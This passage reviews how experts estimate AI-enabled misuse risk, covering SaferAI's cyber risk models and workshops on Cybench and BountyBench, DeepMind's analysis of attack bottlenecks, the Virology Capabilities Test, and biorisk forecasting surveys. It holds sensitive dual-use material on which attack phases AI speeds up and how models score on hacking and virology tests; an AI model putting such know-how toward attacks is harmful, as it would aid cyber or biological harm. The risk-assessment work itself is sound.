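The modellers then decide how the techniques fit together. Suppose two techniques each work 30% of the time, independently of each other. An attacker who needs both to work succeeds 9% of the time, an attacker who can try both but needs only one to work succeeds 51% of the time, and an attacker who can try only one succeeds 30% of the time. This decision, made before any expert gives a number, can change the result more than fivefold, so reviewers should check the structure as well as the estimates.

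### Three false estimates

One specialist reviewed each of the nine baseline models, and Murray and colleagues typically accepted any changes the reviewer suggested. A single person could therefore greatly influence a scenario's numbers. The falsified estimates described earlier tested this kind of review. The reviewer knew the scenario might contain false values, but not how many or where.

| Step | Original best estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's response |
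|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining greater access rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

He clearly rejected the false figure for collecting data, which had been altered the most. His other two objections were mild. He gave no figure of his own for access rights, so it is hard to tell whether he was closer to 70% or 90%.

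Murray and colleagues print his comments on the three false estimates but not on the other nine, and the strength of the result depends heavily on how many of those nine he also objected to. If he objected to none of them, the probability of picking out the three false estimates by luck was 1 in 220. If he objected to six of them, the probability that his nine objections would include all three false estimates by luck was 38%.

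Even if he approved all the genuine estimates, three successes are weak evidence of how many errors he would usually catch. A reviewer who notices only half of all false values would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The warning he received also probably made him more suspicious than usual. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks, but one reviewer is not enough to show that. The check is easy to run, and it would be much more informative with several reviewers, no warning, and a record of their objections to the genuine estimates.

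### Finding the expensive steps

Google DeepMind's approach relies more on records of real attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with breach investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant and a public database of major incidents. They chose seven types of attack because they were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. SaferAI took these seven types as its starting point.

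SaferAI asks how likely each step is to succeed, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues ask how many resources it takes. They argue that some phases of an advanced attack take so much skilled work that only well-funded groups can manage them. An AI system that greatly reduced that work could let many more people attempt such attacks. They call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

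To find the bottlenecks, they drew up a list from Mandiant's data and then checked it with ten offensive security experts from Google. Each expert took two of 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards and estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each phase. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. They gave ranges and said how confident they were. Seven attacks had two experts each, and the other six had one. Afterwards, experts who had covered the same attack could read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. For the other six attacks, a second expert commented anonymously on the first expert's answers.

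Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven cases and took 19%. These are probably averages over all 13 cases, because the averages for all seven phases add up to about 100% and some are below 10%. Rodriguez and colleagues, however, appear to describe them as averages over only the cases where the phase was a bottleneck.

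A single unusual case can greatly change some of the cost figures. The last phase, in which attackers carry out their final aim, cost an average of $525,000 in the cases the paper counts, but $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack. A single poor estimate can also have a large effect, because each attack had only one or two experts.

Using a Google specialist as the imagined attacker makes the estimates comparable, but they show where a professional would spend time, which may not be where an amateur would get stuck. Cost and probability can also identify different obstacles. A step that takes five minutes but usually fails, and that an attacker can try only once, would be low-cost in DeepMind's analysis but critical in SaferAI's. Murray and colleagues prefer probability because it applies to more kinds of risk and doesn't require converting time, money and knowledge into one unit, though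 they say cost may give a simpler measure of uplift.

Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and similar tasks, but only about 6% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. These scores are well out of date, but the breakdown shows the advantage of starting from whole attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlooked evasion, where this model did much better.

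### Virologists as test writers

Experts wrote the questions for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists learn much of what the test covers from colleagues and failed experiments, so an outsider could not write the questions from textbooks.

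According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisers recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. Recruits needed at least a year of graduate research experience and averaged almost six. They wrote more than 500 questions based on their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. The organisers then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

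SecureBio counts 68 contributors to the test, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) credits 57 virologists with helping to develop it. The higher count may include people whose questions did not make the final version.

The organisers left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material they considered too hazardous. The test therefore covers methods useful for both legitimate and harmful work, but avoids some of the most dangerous knowledge. The review process also favours questions on which several experts agree, so the test is less informative about problems on which they disagree.

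*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* describes a human comparison in which virologists answered questions matched to the areas they said they knew best, excluding any they had written or reviewed. They could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. SecureBio's multiple-response format requires an answer to include every correct option, so a low score doesn't mean that someone was wrong about nearly everything.

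| | Score | Share of experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average, own areas) | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version, April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% on SecureBio's test. SecureBio reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert and GPT-5.5 was the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already outscored the typical expert. SecureBio published the test in 2025, so a model had this ability for more than a year before the test was available to measure it.

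SecureBio suggests that the gap arises because the official answer to each question is one that a few virologists agreed on, and a model that has learned from the writing of many specialists may be good at predicting what they would agree on. If so, comparing a model with one virologist is a little like comparing a panel with one of its members. The studies of group judgment suggest that several virologists working together would score above 22%, and their score would be a useful second baseline.

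Models now outperform everyone who took the test, which further limits the human comparison. The scores can still rank models, but they can't show how far a model has moved beyond human experts. The test has stayed useful for longer than most. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, but the VCT was an exception at the time.

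Models also consistently disagree with the official answers to a few questions. If the experts are wrong about these, a better model could get a lower score. The organisers could ask new specialists to judge the competing answers without telling them which came from a model. The specialists would probably need to discuss each case at length, since individual experts find the questions difficult.

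A high score also falls short of measuring danger. AI Frontiers argues that giving hundreds of millions of people access to expert virology skills raises the risk of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. This assumes that troubleshooting advice is the main thing would-be attackers lack. SecureBio is more cautious and notes that the test covers only standard techniques that researchers use every day. In the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, mid-2025 models did not significantly help people complete the whole sequence of tasks, even though o3 had already beaten most experts on the VCT.

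In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used the VCT as one of three automated tests relevant to known biological weapons, alongside expert red-teaming and uplift trials. This role seems sensible, because a low score would be some reassurance that a model lacks practical knowledge. If the score is high, evaluators need to look at the other obstacles.

### Who decides which abilities are worrying

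Deciding which methods or pathogens deserve a test is a different task from writing a good question about a laboratory method. For a later test on human pathogens, SecureBio relied on an expert panel that identified four groups of viruses as especially concerning for misuse. SecureBio also has a set of 542 expert-selected prompts that separates requests a model should refuse from those it should answer. Both the test and the prompt set involve expert judgments about which biological abilities are dangerous.

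SecureBio's description of the pathogen test gives the panel's conclusions but not its size, how the organisers chose its members, or how much the members disagreed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the list represents broad agreement or the views of one or two persuasive people. The panel's reasons may be an information hazard, but the organisers could publish the number of experts, their fields, the voting procedure and the level of agreement without revealing those reasons.

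### What the chosen scenarios leave out

Experts can study only some of the ways that harm could happen, however carefully they choose their scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where this was a central concern among 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and other SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper, so some of the criticism comes from people who build such risk models.

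If the chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk, adding them up will tend to underestimate the total. Participants suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. A partial model can therefore show that a risk exceeds a threshold, but not that the risk is acceptable. If the quiz league's committee studied two ways of cheating and estimated the expected losses at £150 and £200 a year, the total of £350 would be below its £400 threshold, but other ways of cheating could easily add another £50. If the two estimates came to £450, the committee would already know that the risk was too high.

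The total is a lower bound only if the individual estimates are sound. If experts exaggerate the harm in the scenarios they study, the total may be too high even though other scenarios are left out, so it's safer to call it a partial estimate.

Jackson and colleagues found no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Cybersecurity has established lists of attackers and methods, though coverage is still incomplete. There are no past cases of people losing control of an AI system to suggest what a complete list of those scenarios would look like.

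One proposed reply is to match the model to the decision. A company deciding which of two defences to build first may need only a rough comparison, and missing scenarios may not change the answer, but claiming that a system is safe requires something closer to a worst case. Jackson and colleagues recommend research on how to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.

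Participants also favoured using several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage from cyberattacks but identify the same defence as the one that would reduce it most, which may be enough for a decision. Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with weather forecasting, where analysts combine models and give more weight to those with better track records. AI risk models have no track record for catastrophes, so analysts would need another way to choose the weights.

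Agreement between models is also less reassuring if they share the same omissions. SaferAI borrowed DeepMind's attack types for its scenarios of AI-enabled cyberattacks, so an attack missing from DeepMind's list could easily be missing from both sets of scenarios. A more independent check would be to ask a second group of experts to write scenarios before they see any existing list.

A more systematic search might also find scenarios that experts overlook. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that starts from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of life it could affect. Analysts work forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that could cause them. Murray and colleagues object that this can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The framework keeps them manageable partly by using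 broad risk bands instead of precise probabilities.

Choosing between these approaches means trading coverage against detail. Murray and colleagues say that credible estimates required so much detail that they had to give up some coverage, and that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Workshop participants doubted that this much detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor. More detail also means more pairs of uncertain quantities that might be related, from ten pairs in a risk model with five quantities to 45 in one with ten. Most current risk models assume that the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified because an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others.

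An organiser with limited expert time could start with rough estimates for a wide range of scenarios, then break only those that might change the decision into steps. The rough estimates would sometimes be wrong about which scenarios matter, so a few that seem minor would also be worth examining in detail.

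## Workshops that turned cyber test results into probabilities

Once a scenario is written, experts still have to estimate how much an AI model would help the attacker. In two exercises run by SaferAI, cybersecurity experts looked at tasks from hacking tests and estimated how well criminals would do with a model that could solve them. A pilot published in March 2025 covered one step of an attack, and a larger study published that December covered a whole scenario.

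### The Cybench pilot

The pilot's scenario was an attack by a criminal group on a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the scenario into six parts: the number of groups, how often each one tries, three steps that can succeed or fail, and the damage. The experts estimated the probability of success for only one step, in which a group that has already tricked its way in creates and installs working malware. The organisers chose this step because it depends on coding skill, which several tests measure. They told the experts to assume that the group had full use of the model, so the estimates exclude any protection from a developer's safeguards.

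Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The organisers picked five tasks, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each task, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest task its model could solve. They also supplied a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in a separate study.

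The organisers invited 20 people who knew about both AI and cybersecurity, from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven finished. The organisers later excluded two of the seven after conversations confirmed that these participants had misunderstood the question.

The published table has seven people's answers for the first two tasks and five people's for the other three, so it seems to include the two who left early and omit the two who misunderstood the question. Removing the misunderstood answers is reasonable, but the organisers did so after the workshop and the table doesn't include them, so nobody else can check how much their removal changed the results.

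The workshop took place online and lasted two hours. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation and mixing people from the public and private sectors. Experts spent 15 minutes on each task, which is very little time to understand a problem that took the fastest human team four hours. They had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write down a first estimate, five to discuss it with their group, and two and a half to give a final estimate.

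| Fastest human team | Group A's final estimates (%) | Group B's final estimates (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 | 28 |
| 42 minutes | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 | 36 |
| 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 35 |
| 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 | 48 |
| 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58 |

The second round seems to have corrected at least one misreading. On the easiest task, one expert's first estimate was 75%, three times the baseline. After the discussion, the expert lowered it to 30%, and the mean for the task fell from 35% to 28%.

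The models of the time could reliably solve most tasks that took people up to about half an hour, but few that took longer. Murray and colleagues concluded that these models would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve all of Cybench, they gave a range of 40% to 65%. Group A's average for the hardest of the five tasks was 72% and Group B's was 38%, both outside that range.

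### Two readings of the same test

The disagreement is clear in the fourth task. Group A's final estimates were 60%, 55% and 60%, with a mean of 58%, and both of Group B's were 33%. The median of all five is 55%, and the mean is 48%, more than six points from any individual estimate.

Group A's estimate is 33 percentage points above the 25% baseline, and Group B's is 8 points above it. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the uplift at this step would multiply the expected harm by 2.3 using Group A's estimate and by 1.3 using Group B's.

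The groups agreed that the task was hard. One member of Group A found it very impressive, despite not following every stage, and gave a probability of 60%. A member of Group B admitted they could not solve it in four hours, but gave 33% because building useful tools with a language model is still difficult.

The two groups disagreed about what it would mean if a model solved the task. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves difficult technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. Its members also said that few people know how to use a language model effectively.

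Group B's view combines two doubts that call for different evidence. The first is whether a model that solves puzzles can also handle a long, messy job, which evaluators could investigate with a longer, messier test. The second is whether criminals could get good work out of the model, which evaluators can't answer by testing the model alone. Both doubts are part of the inference gap.

The quiz league's committee could have a similar argument. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of last year's questions right when someone types them in full. Ruth expects it to help cheats a lot because she thinks they mainly lack the answers. Lewis expects it to make little difference because he thinks their main difficulty is typing a question under the table before the quizmaster moves on. The committee couldn't work out who is right from the chatbot's score, even if it were 100%.

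No averaging rule can settle this kind of disagreement. A figure of 48% would be about right if the test were a moderately good guide to real attacks, but neither group argued that it was. The median also depends heavily on who was present. Each group lost a member after the second task. If the member who left Group B had stayed and estimated 33%, the median for the fourth task would have been 44% instead of 55%.

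A linear pool at least preserves both views, but it gives Group A 60% of the weight only because three of the five remaining experts were in that group. Seed questions about malware or company networks might show who knows the subject but not who is right about Cybench. The pilot had no seed questions, and the experts gave single probabilities without ranges, so there was no way to score them.

Group B's estimates are the lower ones, and Murray and colleagues suggest treating them as a conservative lower bound. But for the harder tasks, these estimates come from two people, and the true figure could be lower.

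The discussions also made the five answers less independent. One expert in Group A raised an estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after talking with people who had said 55% and 60%. The gap between the group means grew from 18 to 25 points during that round. On the fifth task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion was a reason to think less about how hard the task was and more about how closely it resembled a real network.

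The groups may also have differed from the start because of who was in them. After just one discussion, their first estimates for the second task were 16 points apart. The organisers could have separated the two explanations by collecting private estimates for all five tasks before anyone spoke. Swapping some members between groups halfway through would also have helped, and it would have exposed each group to the other's argument.

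### What the question left open

During the workshop, the experts raised several points that the question did not cover:

- how well defended the company is;
- how good the average criminal group is at using language models;
- how long the group has to succeed;
- whether the model can solve the task consistently or has done so only once;
- whether it needs one attempt or several;
- whether the task is typical of others that take people equally long.

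The organisers noticed that people were making slightly different assumptions. Two experts who agree about everything else could give very different probabilities if one imagines a group with a week to spare and the other imagines a group with a year. The last point on the list also affects the scale of difficulty. Some tasks take a long time because they are tedious, and others depend on a small piece of specialist knowledge, so solving one may be weak evidence of a model's general ability.

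One expert also used the baseline to infer the attacker's skills, reasoning that a group with a 25% chance of success could probably already do the easiest task, so a model that could do it would add little. This was a sensible way to fill in missing details, but it means a wrong baseline could mislead experts about the attacker as well as give them a poor starting estimate.

Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each new task, because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty. They could resist this to some extent, as two members of Group A gave lower final estimates for the third task than for the second. One of them considered the third task more tedious than creative. Still, the order may account for part of the rise from 28% to 58%. Organisers could show each expert the tasks in a different order and check whether the harder ones still get higher estimates.

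### The ransomware panel

In the December study, Murray and colleagues specified their scenario in much more detail. A criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million in resources attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees and demands a ransom. SaferAI's later method also determined whether the model can solve a task consistently, using the nine-in-ten rule described earlier.

This scenario was one of the nine SaferAI had selected, and the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI. For the other eight, the team used language models as simulated experts.

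The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a track record in the field or had joined similar studies, and nine took part. The nine may not be typical of the 43, because people who think this kind of exercise is worthwhile may be more willing to spend several weeks on it. The panel may also not be fully independent of the pilot, since three of the pilot's named participants co-wrote the later paper.

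The scenario had ten factors, including the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the cost to the victim. Each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. The IDEA protocol requires four numbers per estimate, so each expert had to give 400 numbers over the two rounds, as well as written reasons. To limit the work, the team did not ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

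The experts worked in their own time and met online between rounds. Murray and colleagues gave them forecasting advice and some simple calibration exercises beforehand, and superforecasters questioned their reasoning during the discussion. This is a sensible way to combine specialist knowledge with skill at estimating probabilities. However, the calibration exercises were used only for training, not to decide how much weight each expert received.

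Some factors used tasks from Cybench, and others used tasks from BountyBench. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) contains 40 real software flaws for which people had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485. A model can try to find, exploit or fix each flaw. SaferAI used the finding tasks, which it considered the hardest and most relevant.

### Where the panel disagreed

The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the cost of an attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that quantities may have varied more partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds half the time, AI can at most double its chance of success, but it could increase the number of attackers tenfold.

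The experts also disagreed about what keeps people out of the ransomware business. Some thought the main barrier was a lack of trusted partners and a credible name, which an AI model can't supply. Others expected newcomers to manage without them, particularly where the law is weak. On the number of attacks, some emphasised the technical work that AI would save, while others doubted that groups would want the extra police attention.

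These disagreements are about how criminals will choose to behave, and they directly affect the estimate of total harm. If one expert thinks AI will triple the number of attackers and another thinks it will have no effect, their estimates will differ threefold even if they agree about everything else.

The inference gap was widest for persuasion. The team found no suitable test of it, so experts had to judge from hacking tasks whether AI would make victims more likely to pay. Some argued that a model this good at coding would probably be a good negotiator too. Others replied that this was true of older models, but that newer training methods can make models excellent at technical work without making them much better at writing.

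Estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. This could mean that BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or just that its five tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. To find out, the team could ask the same experts about the same factor using both tests.

Two experts gave answers that looked odd. One estimated a factor at only a third of the baseline, and may have overlooked the baseline. The other gave the same figure for all five levels of capability, and may have been careless or may have believed that AI makes no difference to that factor. A facilitator who reads the first-round answers before the discussion can ask the experts to explain answers like these.

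### Agreement with the group is not accuracy

Murray and colleagues had no true values against which to measure the experts' calibration, so they checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when they were further from the group. For each estimate, they measured the width of the expert's range and the distance from the expert's best guess to the group mean. They then calculated a Spearman correlation for each expert, which compares the rank order of these two measurements. It is 1 if the expert's widest range goes with the best guess furthest from the group mean, the second widest with the second furthest, and so on, and around 0 if there is no such pattern.

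The nine correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues take this to mean that some experts adjust their ranges appropriately and others may be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

The argument works best when everyone has the same information. Experts have good reason to be less certain when all their equally well-informed colleagues disagree with them. They have much less reason if they know something the others don't, and may then be right to give a narrow range far from the group's answer.

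Suppose nine quizzers estimate the number of cheats in ten different leagues, and the true number is always about four times their average. A quizzer who stays near the average, and gives slightly wider ranges when straying from it, could get a correlation close to 1 while being wrong about every league. Another quizzer, who has caught several cheats and confidently gives much higher numbers, could be right every time and still get a correlation near 0. Most of a real panel can sometimes be wrong on the same question, as most of the ice-sheet experts were on one of their seed questions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their whole panel could be far from the truth.

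The correlations could also be positive just because the answers use different units. A cost in dollars produces wide ranges and large distances from the mean, while a probability produces small ones. Unless the analysts first put all the answers on a common scale, this difference alone would make the two measures rise together. The paper describes no such step, so the average of 0.38 may overstate how well the experts adjusted their uncertainty.

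The team was wise not to use the correlations as weights, because that would have rewarded conformity. Each run of its simulation uses one expert's set of answers, chosen at random from the nine with equal probability. The final distribution is therefore an equally weighted linear pool of the nine experts' views of the total risk.

A single very high answer, like Dev's estimate of 900 extra cheats, can dominate the mean of such a pool. The panel's estimates were skewed toward high values, and the mean total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values. A reader who saw only the mean might think most of the panel's distribution was near it.

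The way the team turned ranges into distributions may have made the estimates too low. For quantities, it fitted a PERT distribution, a curve with fixed ends a and b and a peak at the expert's best guess m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6.

For example, if the best guess is 200 attackers and the fitted ends are 100 and 1,000, the mean is about 317. The curve gives no probability to numbers above 1,000. This cutoff matters little for a factor with a natural limit, but the worst cyberattacks can cost far more than ordinary ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extremes poorly and recommend estimating them separately.

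### Matching models to the experts' answers

To apply the panel's answers to a real model, analysts have to decide which is the hardest task the model can reliably solve. This isn't simple, because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In the best BountyBench result the team had, an OpenAI system found five flaws, with three attempts at each. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's ranking from easiest to hardest.

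The analysts added the five ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would bring the total above 113, so they treated the system as if it could solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, so an expert who imagined a model that reliably solves all 14 was imagining a rather different system.

The next step also seems to contain a mistake. The human panel had judged only five BountyBench tasks, so the analysts looked for the hardest of these that ranked below 14th. They chose one that is ranked 13th in the text but 16th in the paper's table. If the table is right, they should have used the task ranked third, which would probably have lowered the human panel's estimate of the risk from current models.

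Rounding had the opposite effect on Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks that Anthropic gave it, and the analysts placed it at about the 45-minute level. The closest easier task that the human panel had judged was at the 11-minute level, so the analysts used the panel's answers for that task. Because there are only five levels, a model can improve a lot before its estimated risk changes.

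Models have since reached the top of the Cybench scale. *Section 3*, which summarizes the cyber results in Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers 35 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved 100%. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about leading models' abilities.

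Based on the pilot's figures, a group with one of these models would have a 58% chance of completing the malware step. Group A's estimates put the chance at 72% and Group B's at 38%. A much stronger model would get the same figures, because Cybench has no harder tasks to separate them. SaferAI's own method requires tests on which the best models score well below the maximum, so a new panel would need to use a different test.

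Current models' performance on BountyBench is less clear. The five flaws the OpenAI system found amounted to 12.5% of the tasks. That result dates from 2025, and Murray and colleagues already suspected that it understated what the best models could do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page covers only ten AI agents and has results for 28% of the possible agent-task combinations.

Other evidence now bears on Group B's first doubt. According to The Decoder, a version of Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. A simulated attack is closer to a real operation than a single puzzle, so an expert who said 38% because puzzles are isolated would have reason to raise that estimate. The result doesn't show how well an ordinary criminal group would use the same model.

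### Narrowing the inference gap

More tests like Cybench would not have resolved the disagreement between the pilot's two groups. Murray and colleagues instead recommend tests that more closely resemble the real activity, combinations of tests with different weaknesses, and research into why experts disagree about what a test measures. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements are meaningful, rather than from having too few.

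Uplift studies would address the gap most directly, but nobody can run a realistic one in which a state's best hackers attack a real target. These studies also can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas experts can use a benchmark task to imagine one.

Another approach is to ask experts about an ability directly, without using a test. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, concerns malicious programs that spread themselves between computers. When experts supposed that a particular AI ability that helps people develop worms had become widely available, their median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small and the uncertainty was high. With this approach, experts don't have to interpret a benchmark, but evaluators still have to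 determine whether a given model has the ability.

Estimates like these would be more credible if some of them were tested. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before cyber uplift studies report results. They also say that one of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If the rise occurred, it would be hard to prove that AI was responsible, because AI models and attack trends are both changing quickly.

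A trial with a harmless equivalent of the malware step could test the disagreement between the pilot's two groups more cleanly. Group A expected a success rate of about 58% for a model that can solve the fourth task, while Group B expected about 33%. If the participants were similar to the criminals in the scenario, around 30 independent attempts would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart.

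## Surveys of biosecurity experts about AI and epidemics

In the ransomware study, experts judged each part of an attack and a simulation combined their answers. Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the end result directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), specialists estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic was, and how much more likely it would become if AI models passed certain tests. The institute calls this the largest study of expert views on how language models might help people use biological weapons.

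### Who answered, and what they forecast

The institute recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one or the other. The institute also recruited 22 superforecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Both groups answered the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME report on the Wish Pittsburgh website.

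According to a forum post, *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the institute invited about 1,500 people, so only 3% of them completed the survey. The institute had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. The post recommends giving the results little weight and rates more highly a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited experts took part. That response rate is much better, but 13 people is a very small sample.

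A low response rate is a problem only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a quarter of the 1,500 people invited thought the risk was above 1% a year, and were three times as likely as the others to spend several hours on the survey. They would make up half of the respondents. The median answer would be about 1%, although three-quarters of those invited thought the risk was lower.

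The superforecasters provide a partial check on this, because the institute chose them for their accuracy, not for any interest in pandemics. Their answers were similar to the experts', although in the institute's 2022 tournament the two groups' median estimates of the chance that pathogens would cause human extinction differed more than eightyfold. They may have agreed more closely this time because the new question concerned a much smaller disaster in a single year.

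Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether deliberately or by accident. They then estimated it 13 more times, each time supposing that an AI evaluation had produced a particular result in the first quarter of 2026. The institute reports the median answer to each question.

| Supposition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
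|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The two AI results led to surprisingly similar forecasts. If half of non-experts could make a live virus, one of the main obstacles to an attack would be largely gone. A model that matches virologists at answering questions about laboratory problems would not necessarily help a novice do the work. Yet the median forecast was slightly higher for the question-answering test. Participants may have treated both results mainly as signs that AI in general had become powerful. They may also have thought that obstacles outside the laboratory would keep the risk low in either case.

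The 95% confidence interval around each median in the institute's chart indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of opinion. For 46 answers, a standard interval of this kind runs from about the 16th lowest answer to the 16th highest, so 30 of the experts could fall outside it. The interval would be no wider if 15 of those experts had answered 0.0001% and the other 15 had answered 50%.

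As with other rare disasters, experience is unlikely to show soon who is right. Roughly 250 years would have to pass without such an epidemic before the evidence favoured a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1.

Other surveys have produced higher numbers by asking about broader risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities by 2030. That is nearly 3% a year, about nine times the median expert's 0.3%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the 12% covers other weapons as well as pathogens and comes from different people.

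### What a conditional forecast shows

A conditional forecast is the probability someone would give if they assumed the condition was true, and assuming it may also change what they believe about the rest of the world. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model matching the virologists would cause 1.2 percentage points of extra risk.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid technical progress this year. If progress is rapid, a chatbot has an 80% chance of passing the quiz league's test by spring, and better hidden earpieces make the chance of a cheating scandal 10%. If progress is slow, those chances are 5% and 2%. Ruth's overall forecast of a scandal is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the chatbot passes, progress is 80% likely to be rapid, so her forecast rises to 8.4%. It more than doubles because a pass is evidence that earpieces will improve,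 so banning chatbots would not reduce the chance of a scandal.

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much of a rise in epidemic risk the model itself would cause, whereas someone planning hospital capacity for 2028 would want to know the total rise, whatever its cause. In the 2025 survey, anyone who thought the virology result was years away had to imagine AI progressing much faster than they expected. Other AI tools would presumably have improved too in that scenario, so the 1.5% may include some of the risk from those tools.

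The 0.3% figure also differs from the baselines in SaferAI's cyber studies, because participants did not have to suppose that attackers lacked meaningful help from AI. It is an unconditional forecast, so it already allows for the chance that the virology result arrives in time:

P(epidemic) = P(result) × P(epidemic if result) + P(no result) × P(epidemic if no result).

Suppose one person gave both median answers and thought the result had a 10% chance of arriving by early 2026. The risk without the result would then have to be about 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is roughly 0.3%. The risk with the result would be about nine times the risk without it, whereas dividing one median by the other gives five. If the person thought the result was 20% likely, the risk without it would have to be zero, so anyone who gives these two answers and a probability above 20% is being inconsistent.

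The median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when forecasters assumed that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and that companies selling synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. In the institute's fuller description, leading models must also be proprietary, so the 0.4% does not apply if anyone can download an equally capable model.

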